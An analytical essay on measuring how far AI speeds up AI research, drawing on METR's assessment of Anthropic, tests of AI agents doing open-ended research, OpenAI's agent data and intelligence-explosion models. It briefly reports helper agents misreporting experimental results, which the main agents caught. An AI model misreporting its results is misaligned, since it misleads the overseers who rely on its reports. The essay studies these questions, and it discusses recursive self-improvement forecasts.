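METR's time horizon update includes tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models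 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing tests is part of METR's research, so the first result is relevant to automating AI research. That result would be more informative if we knew how often the same staff find a human colleague's proposal useful.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran the most detailed test of open-ended research. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

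One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, an AI model for tables of data, has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and get AI reviews of its drafts.

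The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1. The reviewers criticised the writing, the choice of data and experiments, and the lack of a significant contribution. The personas reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap.

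The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the original authors', and each agent produced minor findings that interested its reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look better. Helper agents misreported results in five cases, all of which the main agents caught.

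Most of the problems came after the first experiments failed:

- **Giving up on ideas too early.** The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after small or artificial tests, and never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained.
- **Responding badly to criticism.** The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
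- **Using resources poorly.** Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected it again.
- **Forgetting instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Before the test, twelve of the study's co-authors predicted the results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering overestimated its difficulty, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their median probability that a paper would get at least a weak accept was 30%.

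### How much two rejections can prove

Two failures are too few to estimate well how often agents would succeed. If agents had a 30% chance of acceptance on each question, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time. The low scores and the detailed logs are more informative than the number of rejections, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

A third run makes it less likely that the agent software caused the problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, and most of the problems recurred. That agent did find a dataset with real changes over time, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments.

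The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the original authors had much more time and computing power, and nobody gave human researchers the same six days. The human papers were only submissions, so they might not have met the standard for acceptance. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers they graded, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. One of them, Sayash Kapoor, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the weak open-ended results in METR's update.

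Blind review would avoid some of these biases. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed review at a 2025 workshop, and a major language-processing conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, which had some human help. But developers can submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

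Epoch AI's test requires less originality. It gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to reproduce a recent training method, and the best result was about 35% of the gain people had achieved, according to press accounts. If the original method had cut the cost of training by 40%, the agents' version would have cut it by 14%. People had already achieved the full gain, so the agents' shortfall can't be due to the lack of a good solution.

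### How agents do on real work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports data on the tasks the company's researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. By Naam's reading of its charts, agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes of human work without help, and their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

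OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher up to a few days. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so the announcement is consistent with the low success rates without help.

An update followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (subtitled "The jagged frontier"), with these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

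| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the increase in the success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The rate understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

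Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. They completed 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They completed 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. So the difficulty extends beyond choosing hypotheses. Programming inside a large company can also be much harder for AI than programming tests, though these coding tasks may have been longer than the monitoring ones.

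OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, according to Infobae. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

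### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark horizons, estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, are about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

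Part of the difference comes from how each source defines task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, but someone who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. With the full tenfold correction, the remaining gaps are about fourfold for Google and threefold for OpenAI. That is close to Redwood Research's estimate that horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies are a third to a half of those on METR's tests. But the gaps would be larger if the typical expert were only three times faster.

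The measurements differ in other ways too. METR timed people on its tasks, while OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate the time and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The benchmark horizons are also extrapolations. The horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch index, so a five-point error would change Naam's ratio by a factor of two.

Benchmark tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, whereas real tasks often depend on other people's work and have changing goals. Correcting for this difference would remove part of what Naam is trying to measure, because an automated researcher would face the same complications.

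Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Progress looks faster on longer tasks. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. In October, success fell by 11 points when task length doubled. If it falls at the same rate for even longer tasks, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time doubled about twice between March and October, or once every three and a half months. That is close to METR's four-month trend, although changes in delegation may account for part of it.

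Both could be true if agents are quickly getting better at long tasks but only slowly becoming reliable on short ones, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggested. Reliability matters more for unsupervised research, because a long project contains many short steps.

### Whether open-ended skill is delayed or much harder

One explanation for these results is that benchmarks leave out most of what makes research hard. Another is that as models become more capable, they improve at scored tasks first and at open-ended work later.

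If real-world horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, a constant ratio between them is equivalent to a constant delay:

$$\text{delay} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2(\text{ratio})$$

Even Naam's uncorrected ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Adding that delay to a benchmark-based forecast of an automated researcher in two years would give 44 months, a difficulty gap of about 1.8. With a ratio of 3, the delay is about six months.

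The gap could be much larger if real-world horizons grow more slowly. Suppose an automated researcher needs an 80% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. Reaching that from 16 minutes takes about nine doublings, which would take three years if each doubling takes four months and six years if each takes eight. Nobody knows whether a one-month horizon would be enough, or whether choosing good research questions depends on task length at all.

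For well-defined tasks that researchers delegate, OpenAI's figures show success on long tasks rising quickly, which suggests that the difficulty is temporary. The engineering results in Kirgis and colleagues' test also suggest this, because agents handled work that most of the co-authors had expected them to fail at.

There is much less evidence about research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from about the same time, so their results can't show a trend. In their early trials without extended reasoning, the literature reviews and writing were much worse, but the main failures were the same. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests was useful, but a score of zero doesn't show whether models are just below the standard or far below it.

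Models may also improve more slowly at judgement. Training them to choose a research direction is hard because success may take months to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that the faster progress may not extend to work that is harder to check.

If AI reviewers learned to recognise good research, developers could use their judgements as a training score. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents' own reviewers consistently rejected weak papers, but they never reviewed a good one, so they may reject everything. In METR's update, the models were also poor at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason to doubt that AI reviewers can recognise good research.

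Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI progress may not require the skills they tested. If much of the work at AI companies is improving measurable scores, agents could speed that work up considerably before they can write a paper an expert would accept.

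## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Tests of AI research skills show which tasks an AI system can do, but not how much faster a company improves its models by using that system. This speedup, called acceleration, is how many times faster overall AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. It is usually much smaller than uplift, which is the gain in a single researcher's work. Companies have published more figures for uplift, which they mostly get by asking their own staff.

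### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

In spring 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each small enough to finish in an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens while they worked and reported how long they had taken.

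After adjusting for the developers' forecasts, METR found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% more productive, an uplift of 1.2. The measured uplift was about 0.84 (1 divided by 1.19), so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.4.

The trial was small, and the developers knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how they worked. They also used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's reports that AI has sped them up.

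METR's follow-up in early 2026 was less conclusive. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* reports that METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase because of selection effects. A selection effect could arise if developers held back the tasks AI does best to avoid doing them by hand, which would make such a trial harder to run as the tools improve. For example, if AI saved 80% of the time on half of their tasks and nothing on the other half, and they held back the first half, the trial would find no benefit even though AI would save 40% of their time overall.

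Anthropic's staff surveys have no control group. According to a thread wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) gave heavy users' own estimates of their uplift, with a median of 2 and a mean of over 3. A few very high answers can cause such a difference. For example, answers of 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8 have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.1.

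In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average by October 2026, double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5. The figures come partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as a company-wide acceleration.

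The error in the 2025 trial isn't large enough to explain an answer of 12, though, because dividing 12 by 1.4 still leaves an uplift of more than 8. A bigger problem is that people may mean different things by "12 times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition called serial labour acceleration. An uplift of 4 in this sense means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, on everything from coding to meetings. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4 at the time.

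Under a looser definition, the same person can honestly report a much larger uplift. A researcher who used to make one chart a day might now make twelve, but if the first two contain nearly everything worth knowing, the other ten add little to the research.

### Counting code and tasks

Company records are less affected by memory and mood. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before AI tools became common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

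Merged code is at least better evidence than code that only passes automatic tests. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The code counted at Anthropic had been merged, so a person or an automated system had accepted it.

The benefit to research of eight times as much code depends on how important code is. If research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of 1/3, eight times the code doubles output. If the power is 1/5, output rises by only about 50%. The share of code that Claude writes is even harder to interpret, because an engineer could spend most of the day checking code that Claude wrote in minutes.

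Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development work Claude "leads". A September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26%, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doesn't by itself show how much faster the work goes, since AI might take over a quarter of the tasks without finishing them any sooner.

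### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, measured acceleration more directly and from outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses of its progress. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

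*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's judgement that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR "would not be surprised" if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Those two figures are rough judgements, although some accounts present them as the ends of a confidence interval. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the main estimate, but considerable disagreement remained, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report.

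The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For each result, the last column of the table shows how many months it would take at the earlier rate to match one year of Anthropic's progress at the later rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|
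| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 20 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 24 |

The range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects differences between methods, not just random variation within one. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

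METR offered two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. The other is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case, those companies' scores are a poor guide to real progress, and 1.4 may be too low.

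### Which models the estimate depends on

METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR had data on newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a steady rate of progress with one sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

In its earlier figures, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a jump equal to roughly five months of progress. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend, which Anthropic treated as within the normal error.

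Measuring progress over a short period around such a jump can produce a very high estimate of its pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the pace at more than four times normal and extrapolates to a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, far longer than METR can measure reliably. METR's estimate for the whole year to October is less than half that pace. The newer models make it less likely that the acceleration came from one lucky release, but people outside Anthropic can't test those models.

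Progress can also speed up because people find a better method. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capabilities and checked which best predicted data it had left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This seemed to come from reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the whole increase after October 2025. Later improvements to the same method might explain some of it.

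Revenue is a worse measure of acceleration because the mix of companies changes. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's growth did. For example, if a company growing 3.5-fold a year has 80% of the revenue and one growing tenfold has 20%, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

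METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader progress. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes underestimated how much a model's practical effects grew.

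### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. At that share, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. If the true increase is only to 1.3 times the earlier pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other possible causes include better ideas from people, more experiments and better training data. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its reasons for giving AI most of the credit a year later aren't public.

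Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting them, and contributed much less by working alone. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

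This fits the tests in which AI agents did the engineering well but failed at open-ended research. People can choose the question and judge the results while AI does most of the work in between. A company can therefore double its pace before anyone has overcome the first difficulty, building an AI that can do research unaided.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of new methods, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Gains could also become steadily harder to find even if no obstacle is visible over one year.

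### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on unpublished evidence.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

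Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Zvi thinks the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full report. His view is plausible, since METR called the missing evidence the most informative, but informative evidence can also be hard to interpret. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on METR's judgement has mainly the index, which by itself is consistent with anything from a slight to a nearly threefold acceleration.

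Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour a high or a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, and rapid progress may attract investors. But a twofold acceleration is a warning sign under its safety policy, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research were too low. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this estimate than before, because its models were close to the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

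A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

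### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's test for dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

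Anthropic said in a document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against the policy.

METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter, because its baseline and scope differ from the policy's. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic once kept up a pace 20% faster than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration would be only about 1.6-fold against the policy's baseline. The policy also covers capabilities overall, but METR's main estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

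Anthropic's August statement instead compared the pace of research with what it would be at the same moment without AI. If ideas have become harder to find, research without AI might now move at only 80% of its old pace. A company moving 1.9 times as fast as before would then be moving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both software and compute, and AI has sped up only the software part, which requires experiments as well as researchers.

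She starts by separating software from compute. If software provided a share *s* of earlier progress and compute still grows at its old rate, software progress has to run

$$S = 1 + \frac{P - 1}{s}$$

times as fast as before for overall progress to run *P* times as fast. When software provided half of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast. When it provided two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

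Cotra then uses a standard economic model in which labour and compute for experiments can partly replace each other, and assumes the two are about equally important. With the same compute, four times the labour only doubles software progress, so the required uplift is the square of *S*. Software that improves two to three times as fast requires an uplift of about 4 to 9.

The table shows how much this result depends on METR's estimate, if software provided half of earlier progress.

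| Overall acceleration | Software progress must be faster by | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. For example, if software normally doubles every nine months but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months, Anthropic would be one doubling ahead of where it would otherwise be. If each doubling makes further progress 29% slower, as in an earlier example, the required uplift rises from about 6 to about 12.5. Cotra settles on roughly 10 but says the real figure could be much higher or lower.

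She compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher at Anthropic experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't divide one line of thought and finish it in a tenth of the time. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The staff's estimate of 12 is surprisingly close to Cotra's result. The two are fairly independent, since she worked from the pace of progress and the staff from their impression of their own work. But her inputs are uncertain enough that her calculation could also have matched a staff estimate of 3 or 25, and the staff weren't necessarily using her strict definition of uplift.

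The equal weighting of labour and compute is another weak point. In the same model, tripling software progress requires an uplift of about 5 if labour has 70% of the weight, and about 39 if it has 30%. If labour and compute can't replace each other as easily as the model assumes, even a very large uplift might not be enough without more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, they would have needed less help from AI.

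### How the results compare with expectations

Forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, according to Zvi, while METR's index estimate is 90%. If 80% of the extra progress comes from AI, AI's contribution was about two to five times what he expected. But METR said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 30%, the top of his range, so he may turn out to be nearly right.

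Before the assessment, METR thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more.

If the doubling is real, people who expected little acceleration by 2026 overestimated how hard it would be for AI to speed up AI research. They seem to have been wrong mainly about how soon AI would become useful to researchers, which is closer to the first difficulty than to the second. The doubling could also support the sceptics, because a tenfold uplift, an enormous change in how people work, may have produced only twice the progress.

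That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the uplift of 10 or 12 is for October 2026, while the index covers a whole year. Anthropic staff reported uplifts of about 2, 4, 6 and 12 with successive models. The geometric mean of those figures is about 5, so the year's acceleration may have required only half as much help as the October figure suggests. If Cotra's square rule is right, progress should also have been faster at the end of the year than the year's average.

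The next doubling of the pace of progress might need a proportionally smaller increase in uplift than the first did. With software providing half of earlier progress, Cotra's rule gives an uplift of 9 for a doubled pace and 49 for a fourfold one. The second doubling therefore requires multiplying uplift by about 5.4 rather than 9, because software accounts for a larger share of progress after the first doubling. If uplift doubled every four months, the second doubling would take about ten months, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

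The most dramatic forecasts that followed METR's report rely on extrapolations like this. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that AI will take over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the earlier work. But so far AI has mostly sped up research as an assistant, and the work people still do includes choosing the questions and judging the answers, the tasks AI has done worst at in tests.

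## What evidence would show a large gap or a small one

If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet AI agents still fail when they run a research project alone. People who expect self-improving AI soon cite the doubling, and sceptics cite the failures. Even an impressive result supports one view over the other only if it was more probable under that view.

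### A worked example

In this example, the difficulty gap is small if self-improving AI takes at most twice as long as people at the leading AI companies expect, and large if it takes at least five times as long. For simplicity, we ignore everything in between and start from even odds. All the probabilities are invented.

Suppose an AI-driven doubling of pace had a probability of 0.5 if the gap is small and 0.2 if it is large. Seeing the doubling then raises the probability of a small gap from 50% to

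$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 71\%$$

Now suppose failure at open-ended research had a probability of 0.4 if the gap is small and 0.8 if it is large. The odds of a small gap were 2.5 to 1 after the doubling. The failure halves them to 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%.

This calculation assumes that the two observations are independent once we know the size of the gap, which is wrong if they share another cause. For example, companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Whether the gap is small or large, that training could make the models excellent coding assistants, which speeds up research, but leave them poor at judging research. If the training caused the doubling, we should have expected the failure too. Suppose that, given the doubling, the probability of failure was 0.7 with a small gap and 0.8 with a large one. The failure then lowers the probability of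 a small gap only from 71% to 69%.

Evidence for one side can also look stronger than it is when estimates rely on the same measure. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and the one in Anthropic's system card both use the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Counting them as two independent doublings would raise the probability of a small gap to 86%, but a fault in the index would affect both estimates.

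### Observations that would separate the two views

| Observation | Expected if the gap is small | Expected if the gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review of research done entirely by AI | Acceptance rates soon approach those of human papers | Occasional acceptances, mostly for minor results |
| Pace of progress once compute stops growing faster | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls |
| Work without an automatic score | Improves about as fast as scored work | Falls further behind |
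| Far more AI labour with the same compute | Progress speeds up a lot | Progress soon reaches a plateau |

Blind review of AI-written papers is informative only if developers disclose every submission. If a weak system has a 10% chance of acceptance per paper, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten papers accepted, so a single publicised success is likely even if the gap is large. The venue also matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that workshops like the one that accepted an AI-written paper in 2025 can have lower standards than main conferences.

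Chan and colleagues think a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, and examine what might prevent it. They think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent it, though the data are limited. The evidence on compute is mixed, and a shortage of data could matter more in fields like biology than in AI research. They found little direct evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, or about slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they conclude that AI's help with research is not yet strong enough to drive such an explosion but is probably getting close.

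People could test their model's prediction after full automation. If software first takes 4.5 months to double, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. Progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. If r were instead 0.75, as in an earlier example, the first three doublings would take 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 months. Reliable measurements of software could therefore distinguish the two cases within about 16 months.

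The year and a half depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work they also expect. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is less extreme, giving a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

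We would need to see what happens when compute grows more slowly to test whether acceleration can sustain itself before full automation. Companies' compute has kept growing so far, which makes it hard to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of compute. A shortage of power or money could provide a natural experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress kept speeding up while compute growth slowed, the compute bottleneck would look much less serious.

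For work without an automatic score, the latest evidence favours the sceptics. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One round of tests can't show whether the models are catching up, so repeating the same tasks with later models would be more informative.

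AI labour could soon increase enough to test for a plateau. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

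But a plateau might come too late to serve as early evidence. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 before a lack of compute stopped further gains. A company's software progress could therefore become ten times faster even if compute will eventually stop the acceleration. Stronger bottlenecks are easier to rule out. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's software improves two to three times as fast as before already counts against a limit that low, unless researchers also got much more compute for experiments.

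### Experiments on the disputed quantities

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), two researchers argue that more theory and more statistics on past data will add little. They propose three kinds of experiment:

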